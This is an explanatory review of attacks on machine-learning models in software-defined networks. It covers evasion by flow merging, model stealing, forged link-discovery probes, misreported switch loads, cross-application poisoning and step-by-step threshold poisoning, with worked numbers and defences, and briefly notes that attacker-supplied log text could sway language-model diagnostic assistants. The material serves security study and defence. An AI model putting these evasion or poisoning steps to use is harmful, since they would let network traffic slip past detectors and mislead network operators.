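# Attacks on Machine Learning in Software-Defined Networks: Poisoning, Inference and Model Stealing

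## What does machine learning do in a software-defined network, and where can an attacker reach it?

In a software-defined network (SDN), a central program called the controller has a view of the whole network, decides how traffic should move, and sends instructions to the switches, which carry them out. In a conventional network, each router works out its own forwarding, and administrators configure the routers one by one. SDN grew out of research at Stanford University in the 2000s. Google had rebuilt its internal network on this design by 2012, and *EnvelopeTC* (2026), a proposal for a new traffic-control scheme, describes SDN as the dominant way to run large data-centre and wide-area networks.

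Central control suits machine learning because measurements from all the switches arrive in one place and a model's output can take effect anywhere in the network. Researchers have used this to build models that detect attacks, classify traffic, choose routes and cut off infected machines. The same arrangement makes a model's mistakes more harmful. In an early survey, *The Challenges in SDN/ML Based Network Security*, Nguyen (2018) pointed out that a security model attached to the controller influences routing across the entire network, which makes the model itself worth attacking.

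### One new flow, step by step

An SDN has three layers. The bottom layer is the data plane, made up of the switches that forward packets. The middle layer is the control plane, the controller logic that decides how the switches forward them. The top layer contains applications, such as a firewall, a load balancer or an attack detector, which read the controller's view of the network and request changes to the network. Machine learning models usually belong to this top layer.

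The controller and the switches need a common protocol. The best known is OpenFlow, and the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch v1.5.1* (2015) specifies what a switch must do to support it. Such a switch holds one or more flow tables, each with limited room for flow rules. A rule has fields to compare with a packet's header, instructions for the packets that match, and counts of the packets and bytes matched so far. A flow is a run of packets that share those header values, such as everything one laptop sends to one web server.

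Suppose the laptop contacts that server for the first time, in a network that sets up its rules on demand.

1. The first packet reaches the nearest switch, which compares the header with its flow table, highest-priority rules first. Nothing matches.
2. A special rule for such misses settles what happens next. The switch may drop the packet, try another table or refer the packet to the controller. In this network it does the last, and the message it sends is a packet-in.
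3. A detector (a trained classifier that labels traffic as benign or as a kind of attack) works on numbers, not on raw packets. So a program computes features: packets per flow, the share of connections that carry a given flag, how widely the source addresses spread. One packet yields very little of this. Most features summarise recent traffic, and the switches' counters supply much of the material.
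4. The model turns the features into a label, often with a score attached.
5. The controller installs a flow rule, which forwards the flow if the label is benign and drops it otherwise. As Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues, in *Examining the Robustness of Learning-Based DDoS Detection in Software Defined Networks*, explain, a malicious flow needs a rule too. Without one, its packets would keep going up to the controller and add to the load there.
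6. Later packets match the new rule and bypass the controller. The switch counts them, and the controller collects the counts along with link reports and other measurements. Together these make up the telemetry.
7. Every so often the operator retrains the model, because traffic changes and so do attacks. Nguyen (2017), in *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain*, describes the cycle in a security operations centre: analysts prepare the data, adjust thresholds to hold down false alarms, monitor live traffic, and begin again.

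The OpenFlow standard also lets a controller install rules in advance rather than on demand, so a new flow may match a rule immediately and never cause a packet-in. A detector can still run in such a network, using counters that the controller collects at intervals. But an attack that relies on unfamiliar packets to trigger a response from the controller fails if existing rules already cover those packets.

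### What the models are for

Most detectors come from supervised learning. The designer gathers examples, each a list of features *x* with a known label *y*, and picks a function *f* with adjustable parameters *θ*. Training searches for the parameters that make the average error on the examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of examples and *L* is a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. After training, *f* assigns labels to unlabelled traffic. Because *f* depends on the examples, anyone who can alter enough of them can alter *f*.

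Nguyen tabulated ten machine-learning systems for SDNs from 2017 and early 2018, which give a fair idea of the range. FADM detects denial-of-service floods, in which an attacker overwhelms a service with traffic. It measures how spread out certain header values are and passes the result to a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a dividing surface between two classes. AWESoME classifies web traffic by service in real time at the edge of the network, then derives rules for each service. AMPS uses a decision tree with 40 features to recognise the application behind each flow, and routes flows over several paths accordingly. Nguyen lists success rates of 90% for AWESoME and 98% for AMPS, but the two figures aren't comparable because they come from different tasks and data.

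High scores are easy to find in this field. The detector that Abusnaina and colleagues built in 2019 is typical: a convolutional neural network, trained on 81,010 records of laboratory traffic with 68 features each and tested on another 34,717. It told attack from normal traffic with 99.83% accuracy. (The paper prints a false-negative rate of 0.05% and a false-positive rate of 0.34%. With 13,641 attack records and 21,076 normal ones in the test set, those rates imply about 99.77%. Swap them and the headline figure comes out right.)

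Nguyen doubted that such numbers mean much outside the laboratory, for reasons that also matter for security. Much of the training data is synthetic. The common datasets are public, so an attacker can study what a model learned from. Live traffic is greater in volume and more erratic than any of these datasets, and models that did well on benchmarks tend to raise many false alarms on it.

The fourth job is isolating compromised or hostile machines automatically. For this, researchers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions instead of from labelled examples. At each step, a control agent receives a description of the situation, called the state *s*. It chooses an action *a*, such as blocking a machine, and receives a number called the reward *r*. The agent's policy is the mapping from states to actions, and training adjusts the policy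 to collect as much reward as possible over time.

One family of methods does this through Q-values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is an estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well from then on. After each step, Q-learning nudges the estimate towards what just happened:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The next state is *s′*, the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there, *α* sets how far each update moves the estimate, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the current value of "block this machine" is 2, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 3, *α* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9. The new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 2.7 − 2) = 2.85, so the estimated value of blocking rises. If someone had changed the reward from 1 to −1, the estimate would have fallen to 1.85.

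In *EIReLaND* (2023), Cheung, Claypoole and colleagues put such an agent into an SDN controller. Their running example was a SYN flood, which opens many connections to a server and never completes them, until the server has no room for real clients. The state was the source address of a new connection, as four numbers, and the agent could allow or block that address. It earned +1 for each correct choice and −1 for each wrong one, but received the total only at the end of a batch of up to 100 addresses. The team compared several learning algorithms. PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, quickly reached the maximum score of 100, while a neural-network version of Q-learning failed to reach high rewards.

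In that experiment, the system judged a connection by whether it eventually completed. A blocked connection can't complete, so blocking it removes the evidence of whether the block was right. The researchers avoided this problem by letting all traffic through during training, which is fine in a simulation but much less attractive in a working network under attack.

The second is what the agent learned. In the easiest scenario, all legitimate addresses began with 10.1, and the attackers' addresses began with numbers of 100 or more. A decision tree fitted to the trained policy reduced it to one rule: allow the address if its first number is 55 or less. This rule gets a perfect score on the test traffic, but an attacker can get past it by forging an address that begins with 40, and SYN floods already forge their source addresses. The agent learned this shortcut without being corrupted, because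 nothing in its training traffic penalized it.

### How much of this runs in production

SDN is now ordinary infrastructure, but giving learned models real authority over it is not yet common. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, a survey from Nokia Bell Labs and several universities, that data-driven control has mostly stayed inside single domains, such as traffic engineering or the sharing of radio capacity. People still handle complicated workflows, unexpected events and conflicts between goals. Systems built on large language models have started to interpret operators' requests, draft diagnoses and propose configuration changes, but controllers, verification tools and approval procedures still control execution.

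The survey distinguishes three degrees of authority: a system may only advise, act once a person approves, or act alone within set limits. This distinction is useful for judging any attack in the literature, because deceiving a model that only advises wastes an analyst's time, while deceiving one that installs its own flow rules can cut off a customer. It is unclear how many operators let a trained model make security decisions alone, or whether the gap between research and deployment that Nguyen complained of in 2018 has closed.

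There is also pressure to train models more often. According to *EnvelopeTC*, the usual approach of training a model on old traffic records and then loading it into the controller or switches works only as long as new traffic resembles the old. *EnvelopeTC* proposes letting agents at the network's edge keep learning on live traffic, within bounds set by the controller. This would speed up adaptation, but it would also give anyone who can send traffic a way to influence the learning.

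### Four places to attack from

An ordinary host, such as a laptop infected with malware or a virtual machine rented in someone else's cloud, is the weakest position for an attacker and the easiest to obtain. From there, the attacker can observe replies, delays and refusals, but not the flow tables or the model. Delays can reveal whether a packet matched an existing rule, because a packet that has to wait for the controller takes longer. The attacker can also change the timing, volume and contents of the host's own traffic, and often its source address. These changes are enough to influence the features computed from the host's flows and, if the operator retrains on recent traffic, possibly the next version of the model.

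An attacker who controls a switch can do far more. They can read every packet that crosses it (or at least the headers, if the contents are encrypted) and every rule the controller has installed there, so they can see the model's decisions about that traffic. They can also drop or divert packets against the rules, forge packet-in messages, misreport counters, and falsify the link reports that the controller uses to map the network. The counters matter most for a learned model, because the detector's features come from numbers the switch supplies, and a false count looks the same as a true one.

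Applications that run on the controller can read statistics and program switches, so a malicious one may be able to do both across the whole network, depending on the permissions the administrator grants. With broad permissions, it could delete the rule a detector had just used to block a flow, which would undo the block however accurate the detector was. One of the ten systems in Nguyen's table is designed to detect malicious controller applications by combining automated code checking with clustering.

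The last position is the training process, which includes the stored records, the labels, the rewards and the machine that fits the model. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, separate two kinds of access to it. An attacker who can read the training data can train a similar detector of their own, while one who can write to it can change what the real detector learns. They consider reliable access of either kind unrealistic for most attackers, because organisations keep the data on well-protected machines or buy the detector from a vendor who never releases the training data. However, a vendor is an attractive target because one break-in there would affect every customer.

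Periodic retraining makes this position harder to separate from the first. An attacker with one infected laptop can generate traffic, hoping it enters the next training set. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that this amounts to indirect write access, but they call the strategy unfeasible without read access too, because the attacker can't check that the samples were included. That seems a little strong, since an attacker who doesn't need certainty can try anyway and watch whether the network's behaviour changes.

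Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. In a grey-box attack, they know part of it, perhaps some of the features or the type of algorithm. In a black-box attack, they can only observe the model's behaviour, though Usama, Qadir and colleagues (2019), in *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum*, count partial access as black-box too. Apruzzese and colleagues consider the realistic case to be an attacker who alters real traffic and can guess some of the features from general expertise, but gets no feedback from the detector and cannot see its training data. White-box attacks are the least realistic, but they are very common in the research.

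An attacker can often get more feedback from a detector in an SDN than from a conventional one. A conventional detector sends its alerts to an administrator's console, where the attacker can't read them. The paper makes an exception for detectors that drive automatic blocking, because the attacker can then test which connections get through. SDN detectors are often built for automatic blocking. If the controller drops whatever the model flags, a host can learn the model's output by checking whether its packets arrive. However, sending a lot of suspicious traffic may set off other alarms, and packets can go missing for reasons unrelated to the model.

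### What the attacker wants

Attacks on learned models differ most clearly in their aim. Poisoning, which some papers call a causative attack, corrupts the data, rewards or observed states from which a model learns, so that it learns the wrong thing. Evasion leaves the model unchanged and alters traffic so that the trained model misclassifies it. The two can look alike from outside because both let a hostile flow through. But evasion has to succeed again with each new flow, whereas a poisoned model keeps making the same mistake until someone retrains it on clean data.

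Other attackers want information. Network-state inference means deducing the network's rules, load, capacity or policy from how it responds to traffic, and it works even if the network uses no learned model. Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which could reveal, for example, that an organisation had recorded a certain client's connections. Model stealing, or model extraction, means building a copy of a model from its responses. The attacker can then practise evasion on the copy, called a surrogate model, without alerting anyone.

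Nguyen saw model stealing as the natural first attack, because an attacker needs to understand a model before doing much else to it. He cited 2016 experiments by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, in which copying a simple logistic regression took 41 queries on average and copying a small neural network with 20 hidden nodes took 54,100. The larger number would be very conspicuous in a guarded network. Nguyen argued that an attacker may settle for a 90% copy, and that a perfect one isn't worth much when the defenders retune the original so often. Those query counts also come from models that returned a numerical score, and an attacker learns less from each query to a network that only forwards or drops packets.

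Evasion has the longest record of experiments, and a 2019 study by Abusnaina and colleagues shows how it differs in networks. The study began with five standard methods developed to fool image classifiers. These methods slightly change each input value in whatever direction makes the model more likely to err. On paper, they caused the detector described above to misclassify between 62.78% and 99.84% of records, depending on the method.

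The altered records described traffic that could not exist, because network features can't change independently the way pixels in an image can. If the number of TCP packets goes up, every ratio calculated from it must change too. A method that ignores this may even produce an "attack" with zero packets, which the detector will let through but which can't do any harm.

The team's own method, Flow-Merge, starts from an attack record and mixes in a second record, the mask, from the class the attacker wants to imitate. Counts add up. Ratios become weighted averages, with *n* packets of the relevant protocol in the original and *m* in the mask:

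*z* = [*n*/(*n* + *m*)] *x* + [*m*/(*n* + *m*)] *y*

If an attack has 900 packets, 90% of them with the flag that opens a connection, and a mask has 300 packets, 10% of them with the flag, the merged record has 1,200 packets. The share with the flag is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, or 840 packets. All 900 attack packets are still present, so the attack should still work, but the mask hides it by lowering the share from 90% to 70%.

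A mask made mostly of TCP traffic let 98.6% of attack records pass as benign. Masks made mostly of UDP and ICMP traffic let 81.8% and 93.9% pass, respectively. When used to make harmless traffic look hostile so that it would be blocked, the TCP mask succeeded 99.7% of the time and the other two only about 11%. When the model had to name the type of attack, a TCP flood almost never passed for a UDP flood.

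The experiment assumed a white-box attacker, although the merging formula doesn't use the model's internals. It merged traffic records and didn't send merged traffic through a network. The arithmetic is exact for only some of the 68 features. For example, Flow-Merge adds the numbers of distinct source addresses, which overcounts when the two sets of traffic share addresses. Averaging is also inexact for entropy, the measure of spread. The merged records are much closer to possible traffic than those of the image methods, but they don't quite match what a real mixture would produce.

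The researchers also tried the standard defence, adversarial training, which adds altered records with correct labels to the training set. After training on altered records of the normal class, the model detected 89.90% of further altered records from that class and 15.05% of those from other classes. After training on all classes together, it detected 63.01% of altered records when the attacker used masks the defender had seen, and 49.31% when the masks were new.

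## How does false information enter the controller's picture of the network?

The controller's records come from switches, hosts and other applications, and a learned model inherits any errors in them. If the records are wrong, even a perfectly accurate detector gives the wrong answer, because it has classified traffic that doesn't exist.

Falsifying a switch's reports can take an attacker much less work than sending extra traffic. In the Flow-Merge example above, the attacker sent 300 extra packets to lower the share of connection-opening packets from 90% to 70%. An attacker who controls the switch that counts the packets can report 81 opening packets instead of 810, which lowers the share to 9% without any extra traffic. The attacker needs only a rough idea of what the feature measures, not the model's parameters. If the operator keeps the false figures and retrains the model on them, they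 also become poisoned training records.

### Link discovery

To calculate routes, the controller needs a map of the links between switches. It builds the map with probes. Hong, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks*, set out the procedure in 2015, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The controller writes a probe packet that names a switch, say A, and one of its ports (the sockets that cables plug into), say port 2. It sends the probe to A with an instruction to send it out of that port.
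2. The probe travels along the cable and arrives at port 1 of a neighbouring switch, B.
3. B passes the probe to the controller in a packet-in, which states the switch and port where the probe arrived.
4. The controller now has a start (A, port 2) and an end (B, port 1), so it records a link from A to B. Another probe, sent from B, covers the opposite direction.

A probe does not record what it passes through between two ports, so the controller adds a link between them to its map no matter what carried the probe.

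An attacker can forge the probes that the controller uses to discover links. A switch may send probes out of all its ports, including those that lead to ordinary machines, so an infected laptop can receive one and learn the format. The laptop then sends back a probe that names another switch, and the controller records a false link from that switch to the laptop's port.

An attacker can create a false link without forging a probe. Two infected machines on opposite sides of the network relay a genuine probe from one to the other, so the controller records a direct link between two switches that may be ten hops apart. Shortest-path routing favors this link because it appears to be a shortcut. Traffic sent along it either disappears or goes through the attacker's machines, where the attacker can read or change it.

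Hong and colleagues also described an attack on the controller's record of where each host is. The controller updates this record when a packet with a known source address arrives at a new port, because virtual machines often move. An attacker who sends packets with a server's address can make the controller record the server at the attacker's port, and then receive the traffic meant for it. All eight controllers the team examined had these weaknesses. The team demonstrated the attacks in Mininet, a network emulator, and on a small testbed with hardware switches.

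Hong and colleagues' defence, TopoGuard, authenticates probes, which stops forged probes but not relayed ones, because a relayed probe is authentic. TopoGuard therefore also records whether each port leads to a host or a switch, and raises an alarm when a probe comes back through a host's port. When a host appears to move, TopoGuard checks that it has left its old port. Hong and colleagues report that TopoGuard has only a minor effect on the controller's normal operation.

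Attackers can get around the port record with port amnesia. An infected machine briefly takes its network connection down, which makes the controller clear its record for that port. The port can then pass for one connected to a switch. This worked even with TopoGuard running alongside Sphinx, a defence that compares traffic statistics along each flow's path. Ali, Muhammed and colleagues, in *Software-Defined Networks Topology Discovery Security and Drawbacks*, still list port amnesia among the critical threats to link discovery. *Combination Attacks and Defenses on SDN Topology Discovery* also finds that hazards remain despite considerable work on defences.

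Other defences measure how long a probe takes, because a relay adds delay. But delays also vary without a relay, and this method makes many errors.

### A false topology chosen by reinforcement learning

All these attackers start from a host or a switch. In *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (Chen, La Porta and colleagues, 2024), the attacker starts from the control plane. The attacker either runs a malicious application with permission to read the topology and install flow rules, or has taken over one controller in a cluster of controllers that share the work. Either position gives the attacker a lot of access, but many legitimate applications need the same permissions as the malicious one.

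The attack is called Marionette. Suppose switch A connects to switch C, and C connects to switch B. Normally, C returns A's probe to the controller. The attacker gives C a higher-priority rule that resembles ordinary forwarding but also matches A's probe and sends it to B. B returns the probe to the controller, which records a direct link from A to B and leaves C out of that path. The attacker also adds rules on C to forward user traffic between A and B, because the controller won't send C any rules for a path that doesn't include it. Authentication doesn't help because the probe is genuine. The error persists because each new round of discovery finds the same false link.

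Once the map shows a direct link from A to B, some flows that used to avoid C pass through it, where the attacker can eavesdrop on them. In a large network, it is hard to find a few false links that will divert many flows. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for them.

The program's state is the current version of the false map. An action removes two links and reconnects the four free ports differently, or moves a switch to another place on the map. Every switch keeps its original number of links, because a change in that number is easy to detect. The program earns +1 if the map diverts enough flows and still resembles the real one, and −1 otherwise. Resemblance is the share of real links that survive:

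similarity = |*E* ∩ *E′*| / |*E*|

Here *E* is the set of real links and *E′* the set on the false map.

The researchers tried this on two networks. One was a fat tree, a layout common in data centres, with 36 switches, 48 links and 120 flows, of which 52 already passed through the switch where the attacker wanted to eavesdrop. The program found a map that drew four more flows through that switch. When given a higher target, it drew 32 more, bringing the total to 84, and kept about 92% of the links, so it falsified about four. The other network was Chinanet, a backbone with 42 nodes and 66 links, where the attacker wanted to avoid a monitoring point that 51 of 89 flows passed through. The program found maps that diverted four flows away from it, and at most 17, while keeping more than 80% of the links.

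The experiments attack shortest-path routing, which involves no learning. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, but more as a search method than as a trained skill, because the team needed only one successful map and stopped once it had one. On Chinanet, the training never converged. When the program could only swap pairs of links, it found no solution there in 50,000 steps, even for the goal of moving a single flow. The paper correctly argues that trying every possible map would take too long, but it doesn't compare the program with a simpler heuristic search, so it's unclear whether the attack needs learning.

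Chen and colleagues report successful attacks on five open-source controllers and nine discovery protocols. They ran the controller tests on a small example network. The fat-tree and Chinanet figures seem to come from calculating where flows would go under the false map, not from attacking running networks of that size. The maintainers of OpenDaylight, one of the five controllers, acknowledged the vulnerability.

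Several existing tools check new flow rules for conflicts, but they cover only rules that route user traffic, not those that return probes to the controller. Chen and colleagues conclude from the tools' designs that these checks would miss Marionette. Limiting each probe to a single hop would not reliably prevent the attack, because some switches ignore the limit and an attacker who can install rules can reset it. The researchers prefer to randomise the probe's addresses and type every time, so that no rule written in advance can match it. The controller would then have to update a table of the random values at every round of discovery, commonly every 100 milliseconds by their account, and keep it consistent across the cluster. They plan to implement this as a patch but do not test it in the paper.

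### False load reports

A false map changes which paths exist. A compromised switch can also misrepresent how busy it is, and this takes less effort.

In an SDN, a load balancer is usually a controller application that spreads new flows over a pool of equivalent servers or links. At regular intervals it collects a load figure from every switch in the pool, then sends all new flows to the switch with the lowest figure until the next reports arrive. A switch can therefore attract all new flows for one interval by under-reporting its load.

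*Misreporting Attacks Against Load Balancers in Software-Defined Networking* (Burke, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) works out how precisely an attacker can control this. Reporting zero load always wins the interval, but a busy switch that keeps reporting zero looks suspicious. A more careful attacker wants to report a load low enough to win but ordinary enough to go unnoticed. The right figure depends on the other switches' loads, which the attacker can't see.

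An attacker who has compromised one switch can use that switch's load to estimate the distribution of loads at the others, as *Adversarial Network Reconnaissance in Software Defined Networking* (He and McDaniel) describes. This works because switches in the same pool serve similar traffic. In Burke and colleagues' ten-switch pool, the load distributions differed only slightly between switches over ten minutes.

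Suppose the attacker reports values from the lowest fraction *p* of the loads that the compromised switch has seen. Each other switch reports something higher with probability of about 1 − *p*. For a pool of *N* switches, the chance of winning with a false report is then about (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1). When the switch reports honestly, the model assumes it wins its fair share, 1/*N*. To draw a share *T* of all the traffic, the attacker must lie in a fraction *M* of the intervals:

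*M* = (*T* − 1/*N*) / [(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1) − 1/*N*]

Suppose there are ten switches and an attacker wants 30% of the traffic, three times the fair share. An attacker who reports zero load must lie in 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of the intervals. Reporting values from the lowest 1% of past loads raises this to 25%, and values from the lowest 10% raise it to 70%. With values from the lowest 20%, the attack fails, because even lying all the time would draw only about 13% of the traffic (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). An attacker therefore has little room to choose more natural-looking values.

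The attacker may not know *N*, but can estimate it too. For example, 40 flows might arrive in an interval that the switch wins, with each flow lasting five intervals on average and adding 10 kilobits of load per interval. The whole pool then carries about 40 × 5 × 10 = 2,000 kilobits. If the switch's normal load is 200 kilobits, it is probably one of ten.

Burke and colleagues tested the attack on Floodlight, a widely used controller, with an emulated pool of ten switches. Reports came every second, and each attack lasted five minutes. The synthetic traffic had either short flows (about one second) or long ones (about 25 seconds), and the four balancing rules compared load or the number of connections, with or without smoothing over time. With short flows and a 30% target, reporting zero drew 31.7% of the traffic on average, and the disguised version drew 31.2%. With long flows, the shares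 were 22.5% and 21.5%. Smoothing made no real difference, at least when past and present loads were weighted equally.

The paper describes the results as within 2% to 10% of the target, but these are percentage points. An attacker who wants 30% and gets 21.5% is 8.5 points short, which is more than a quarter of the target. The long-flow attacks added between 102% and 142% extra load, whereas hitting the target would have added 200%.

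Part of the shortfall comes from the attack itself. As the compromised switch takes flows, the honest switches become less busy and report lower loads, so a value that used to be low no longer is. In one test with constant misreporting, a load at the 10th percentile moved to the 45th, according to the text, or the 35th, according to a figure caption. With either percentile, the estimated chance of winning drops from 39% to about 2% or less. This can't explain the shortfall in attacks that reported zero, because those reports always won. In those attacks, the cause is more likely that a switch full of long flows is busy, so it stops winning whenever it reports honestly. False reports made up 22% to 24% of the intervals and the switch received 22% to 23% of the traffic, which is consistent with the honest intervals bringing in almost none.

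The natural defence is to check a switch's reports against those of other switches, which also count packets. Sphinx does this for individual flows, but load reports are usually totals for a port. Sphinx also can't verify switches at the edge of the network, where this attack takes place. FlowMon compares the counts at the two ends of a link, which doesn't work at the edge because the server at one end sends the controller no counts. Burke and colleagues suggest checking edge reports against switches further upstream. However, collecting counters too often or from too many switches puts a heavy load on the network, and they leave open how much to collect.

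OpenWatch, another defence, raises an alarm when a switch's load, or a rise in its load, is unusually high compared with that switch's past. Burke and colleagues ran it against a blatant attack that reported zero in about 60% of the intervals and captured about 55% of the traffic. OpenWatch's two tests caught 23% and 2% of the false reports. The paper also gives false-negative rates of 12.5% and 31.1%, which are hard to reconcile with those figures. The underlying problem is that OpenWatch checks each switch only against its own reports.

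Comparing the suspect's reports with those of the other switches worked better. The researchers report that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, signalled a change within seconds. However, with a 60-second window, the signal appears in a window that runs from 800 to 860 seconds, and the attack began at 900. This may be a loose reading of the graph or a false alarm, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. A test that compares medians needed about five minutes with the same window, by which time the attack was over.

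A companion paper, *Stealthy Misreporting Attacks Against Load Balancing* (2024), finds that misreporting also speeds up the inference, so the attacker can start misreporting before finishing it. Over-reporting, which would push traffic onto other switches and perhaps overload them, remains an open problem. It is harder to plan because its effects appear at switches the attacker can't see.

### Data that applications share

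Applications on a controller read and write shared records, such as the list of hosts and their locations. *Software Security in Software-Defined Networking* (2025), a literature review, defines cross-app poisoning as an attack in which an application with few privileges alters these records so that a more privileged one acts on its behalf. For example, an administrator might allow an inventory application to update host locations but not install flow rules, and allow a routing application to do both. If a malicious inventory application writes that the payroll server has moved to port 7, the routing application will install rules that send payroll traffic there, and neither application will have exceeded its permissions.

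Tighter permissions offer only limited protection, because applications have to share data to be useful. Ujcich, Jero and colleagues, whose 2018 work drew attention to the problem, therefore used provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what used it. Their system, ProvSDN, tracks how information passes between applications, so an investigator can trace the false payroll rule back to the inventory application. A later system, PicoSDN, also models the switches, so the investigator can follow a packet across the network as well as through the controller. *SecTracer* (2025) uses provenance to find the root causes of network intrusions.

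Marionette seems to evade PicoSDN, though the evidence is theoretical. PicoSDN's public code lacked the part that builds the provenance graph, so Chen and colleagues drew a fragment of the graph by hand from the published algorithm. PicoSDN starts a new graph whenever the topology changes, and it draws no causal connection from a forwarding rule to a newly discovered link. The false link therefore has no suspicious history, and later records rely on it. The reasoning is convincing, but a working installation might behave differently.

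Applications can also make the controller's records disagree with what a switch does. In *GapFuzz*, Diouf and Klein (2026) had an application with ordinary permission to install rules send two contradictory rules at nearly the same moment to two backup controllers in a three-controller cluster. Both requests succeeded. In one demonstration, all three controllers and the switch's own OpenFlow table then recorded that traffic to a certain address left by port 2. But the switch sent the packets out of port 1, because the part of its software that handles packets kept using an older decision.

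Across seven kinds of contradictory rules, the attack produced such a disagreement in 81.7% of attempts, and 99.4% of the disagreements lasted longer than 30 seconds. Comparing the controller's rules with the switch's OpenFlow table misses many of these cases. The detection rate was 26.6 percentage points lower with that table than with a query about what the switch actually did with a packet. The researchers tested only one version of one controller, ONOS, with a software switch.

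Mobile networks built to the O-RAN specifications, which open the radio equipment to software from different suppliers, have a similar arrangement. Applications on the radio controller share a database of measurements, and some of these applications use trained models. An application that can write to the database could change the signal readings that another application's model takes as input.

### What a learned victim would change

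The load balancers and routing programs in these experiments follow fixed rules. An attacker can calculate in advance how the lowest-load rule will respond to a false report, as Burke and colleagues did with a one-line formula. A trained model is harder to predict. The detector of Abusnaina and colleagues has 68 features, and one false count might or might not flip its answer, depending on how much the model relies on that count. A false count may also be inconsistent with other features, such as a ratio computed from another switch's figures. Experiments on learned models are needed to determine whether this makes them more robust than simple rules or just less predictable, since successful attacks on simple rules don't show which is true.

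False reports can also have lasting effects on models that keep learning. A load balancer without smoothing is affected by a false report only until the next one arrives, but a model trained on false counters, or a control agent that learns from false readings, is still affected afterwards. The same applies to a learned anomaly detector used to detect the misreporting. If its baseline comes from the suspect switch's data, as OpenWatch's does, an attacker who changes the figures slowly might shift the baseline too.

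Language models that help operators diagnose faults would use the same counters and link reports, often together with log messages. A false link report could make a diagnosis wrong. Some log messages also contain text that outsiders supply, such as host names, and an attacker could use this text to try to influence the recommended repair.

A direct test would be fairly easy, at least for load balancing. It could repeat Burke and colleagues' experiment with the same ten switches and false reports, replacing only the lowest-load rule with a trained balancer.

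## How can a learned traffic detector be poisoned?

Poisoning a detector involves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training, which the operator carries out on the clean records together with the attacker's records *P*. Call the resulting parameters *θ*(*P*). The attacker solves the outer problem, which is to pick the records:

choose *P* to maximise *A*(*θ*(*P*)), with at most *k* records in *P*

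Here *A* measures what the attacker wants from the finished model, such as the share of one botnet's flows that it labels benign.

The outer problem takes a lot of computation to solve, because the only exact way to score a set of records is to train a model on it, and there are about 10⁴³ ways to choose 10 records from 100,000 candidates. Attackers therefore approximate, usually with a surrogate model. *Adapt LFA* (2025), an attack on detectors that several sites train together, uses gradients (the directions in which small changes raise the model's error fastest) to decide which labels to change. Many experiments corrupt records at random instead of solving the outer problem, so they may measure much less damage than a careful attacker could do.

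### Moving a threshold

Suppose a detector uses only packets per second and sets its threshold midway between the mean rates of benign and attack traffic. In the training set, the 900 benign records average 100 and the attack records average 1,000, so the threshold is 550.

An attacker adds 100 records at 900 packets a second and labels them benign. The benign mean rises to (900 × 100 + 100 × 900)/1,000 = 180, and the threshold rises to (180 + 1,000)/2 = 590. Floods between 550 and 590 packets a second now get through. This is a small gain for an attacker who supplied a tenth of the benign records, and the detector still catches a flood at 900, even though the attacker labeled 100 records at that rate benign. A neural network with 80 features is a much better target because it can make an exception for one kind of traffic, which a single threshold can't.

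The attacker can also lower the threshold to get harmless traffic blocked. If there are 900 attack records, adding 100 records with a rate of 100 and an attack label lowers the mean attack rate to 910 and the threshold to 505.

Both attacks require control of the labels, which many attackers don't have. Those attackers rely more on repeated retraining. Suppose the detector labels its own new training data. It would label a record at 900 as an attack, so the attacker sends traffic just under 550 instead. Adding 100 such records raises the benign mean to 145 and the threshold to 572.5. Before the next retraining, the attacker sends traffic just under 572.5, and so on.

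How far the threshold drifts depends on what else goes into the training set. If the operator keeps every old record and only the attacker adds new ones, the threshold reaches about 637 after five rounds and keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Normally, though, ordinary traffic arrives too. If the operator trains each time on 900 fresh ordinary records and 100 from the attacker, the threshold goes from 572.5 to 573.6 and then stalls at about 573.7, because the ordinary records pull the mean back down. Even an attacker who supplied half the benign records could raise the threshold only to 700.

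Slow drift isn't always self-limiting, though. An anomaly detector might learn only from traffic it classifies as normal and set its threshold at three times the mean. If the attacker supplies at least a third of the records, the threshold can rise without limit, because each increase allows an equal or larger one next time. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) studied contaminated training data for detectors that learn without labels, and noted that poisoning had received little attention in intrusion detection until then.

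### Who writes the labels

SDN researchers often label traffic records by the role of the host that produced them, rather than one by one. *Machine-Learning Techniques for Detecting Attacks in SDN* (Elsayed, Le-Khac and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure. Researchers build a simulated network, have some hosts behave normally and others launch attacks, and extract features from each group's traffic separately. The resulting datasets were often small. One listed in the paper had 300 samples, so a single false record would make up a third of a percent of it.

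A working network has no such script, so an analyst, a rule-based tool or the existing detector has to label each record. The attacker's options depend on which of these does the labelling.

Label flipping changes the labels on traffic records but not the records themselves. The attacker needs write access to the training process or to the tool where analysts record their verdicts. Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2023), in *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, flipped between 10% and 70% of the labels in two well-known datasets. The upper end of that range is useful as a stress test, but an attacker with that much access could probably disable the detector directly.

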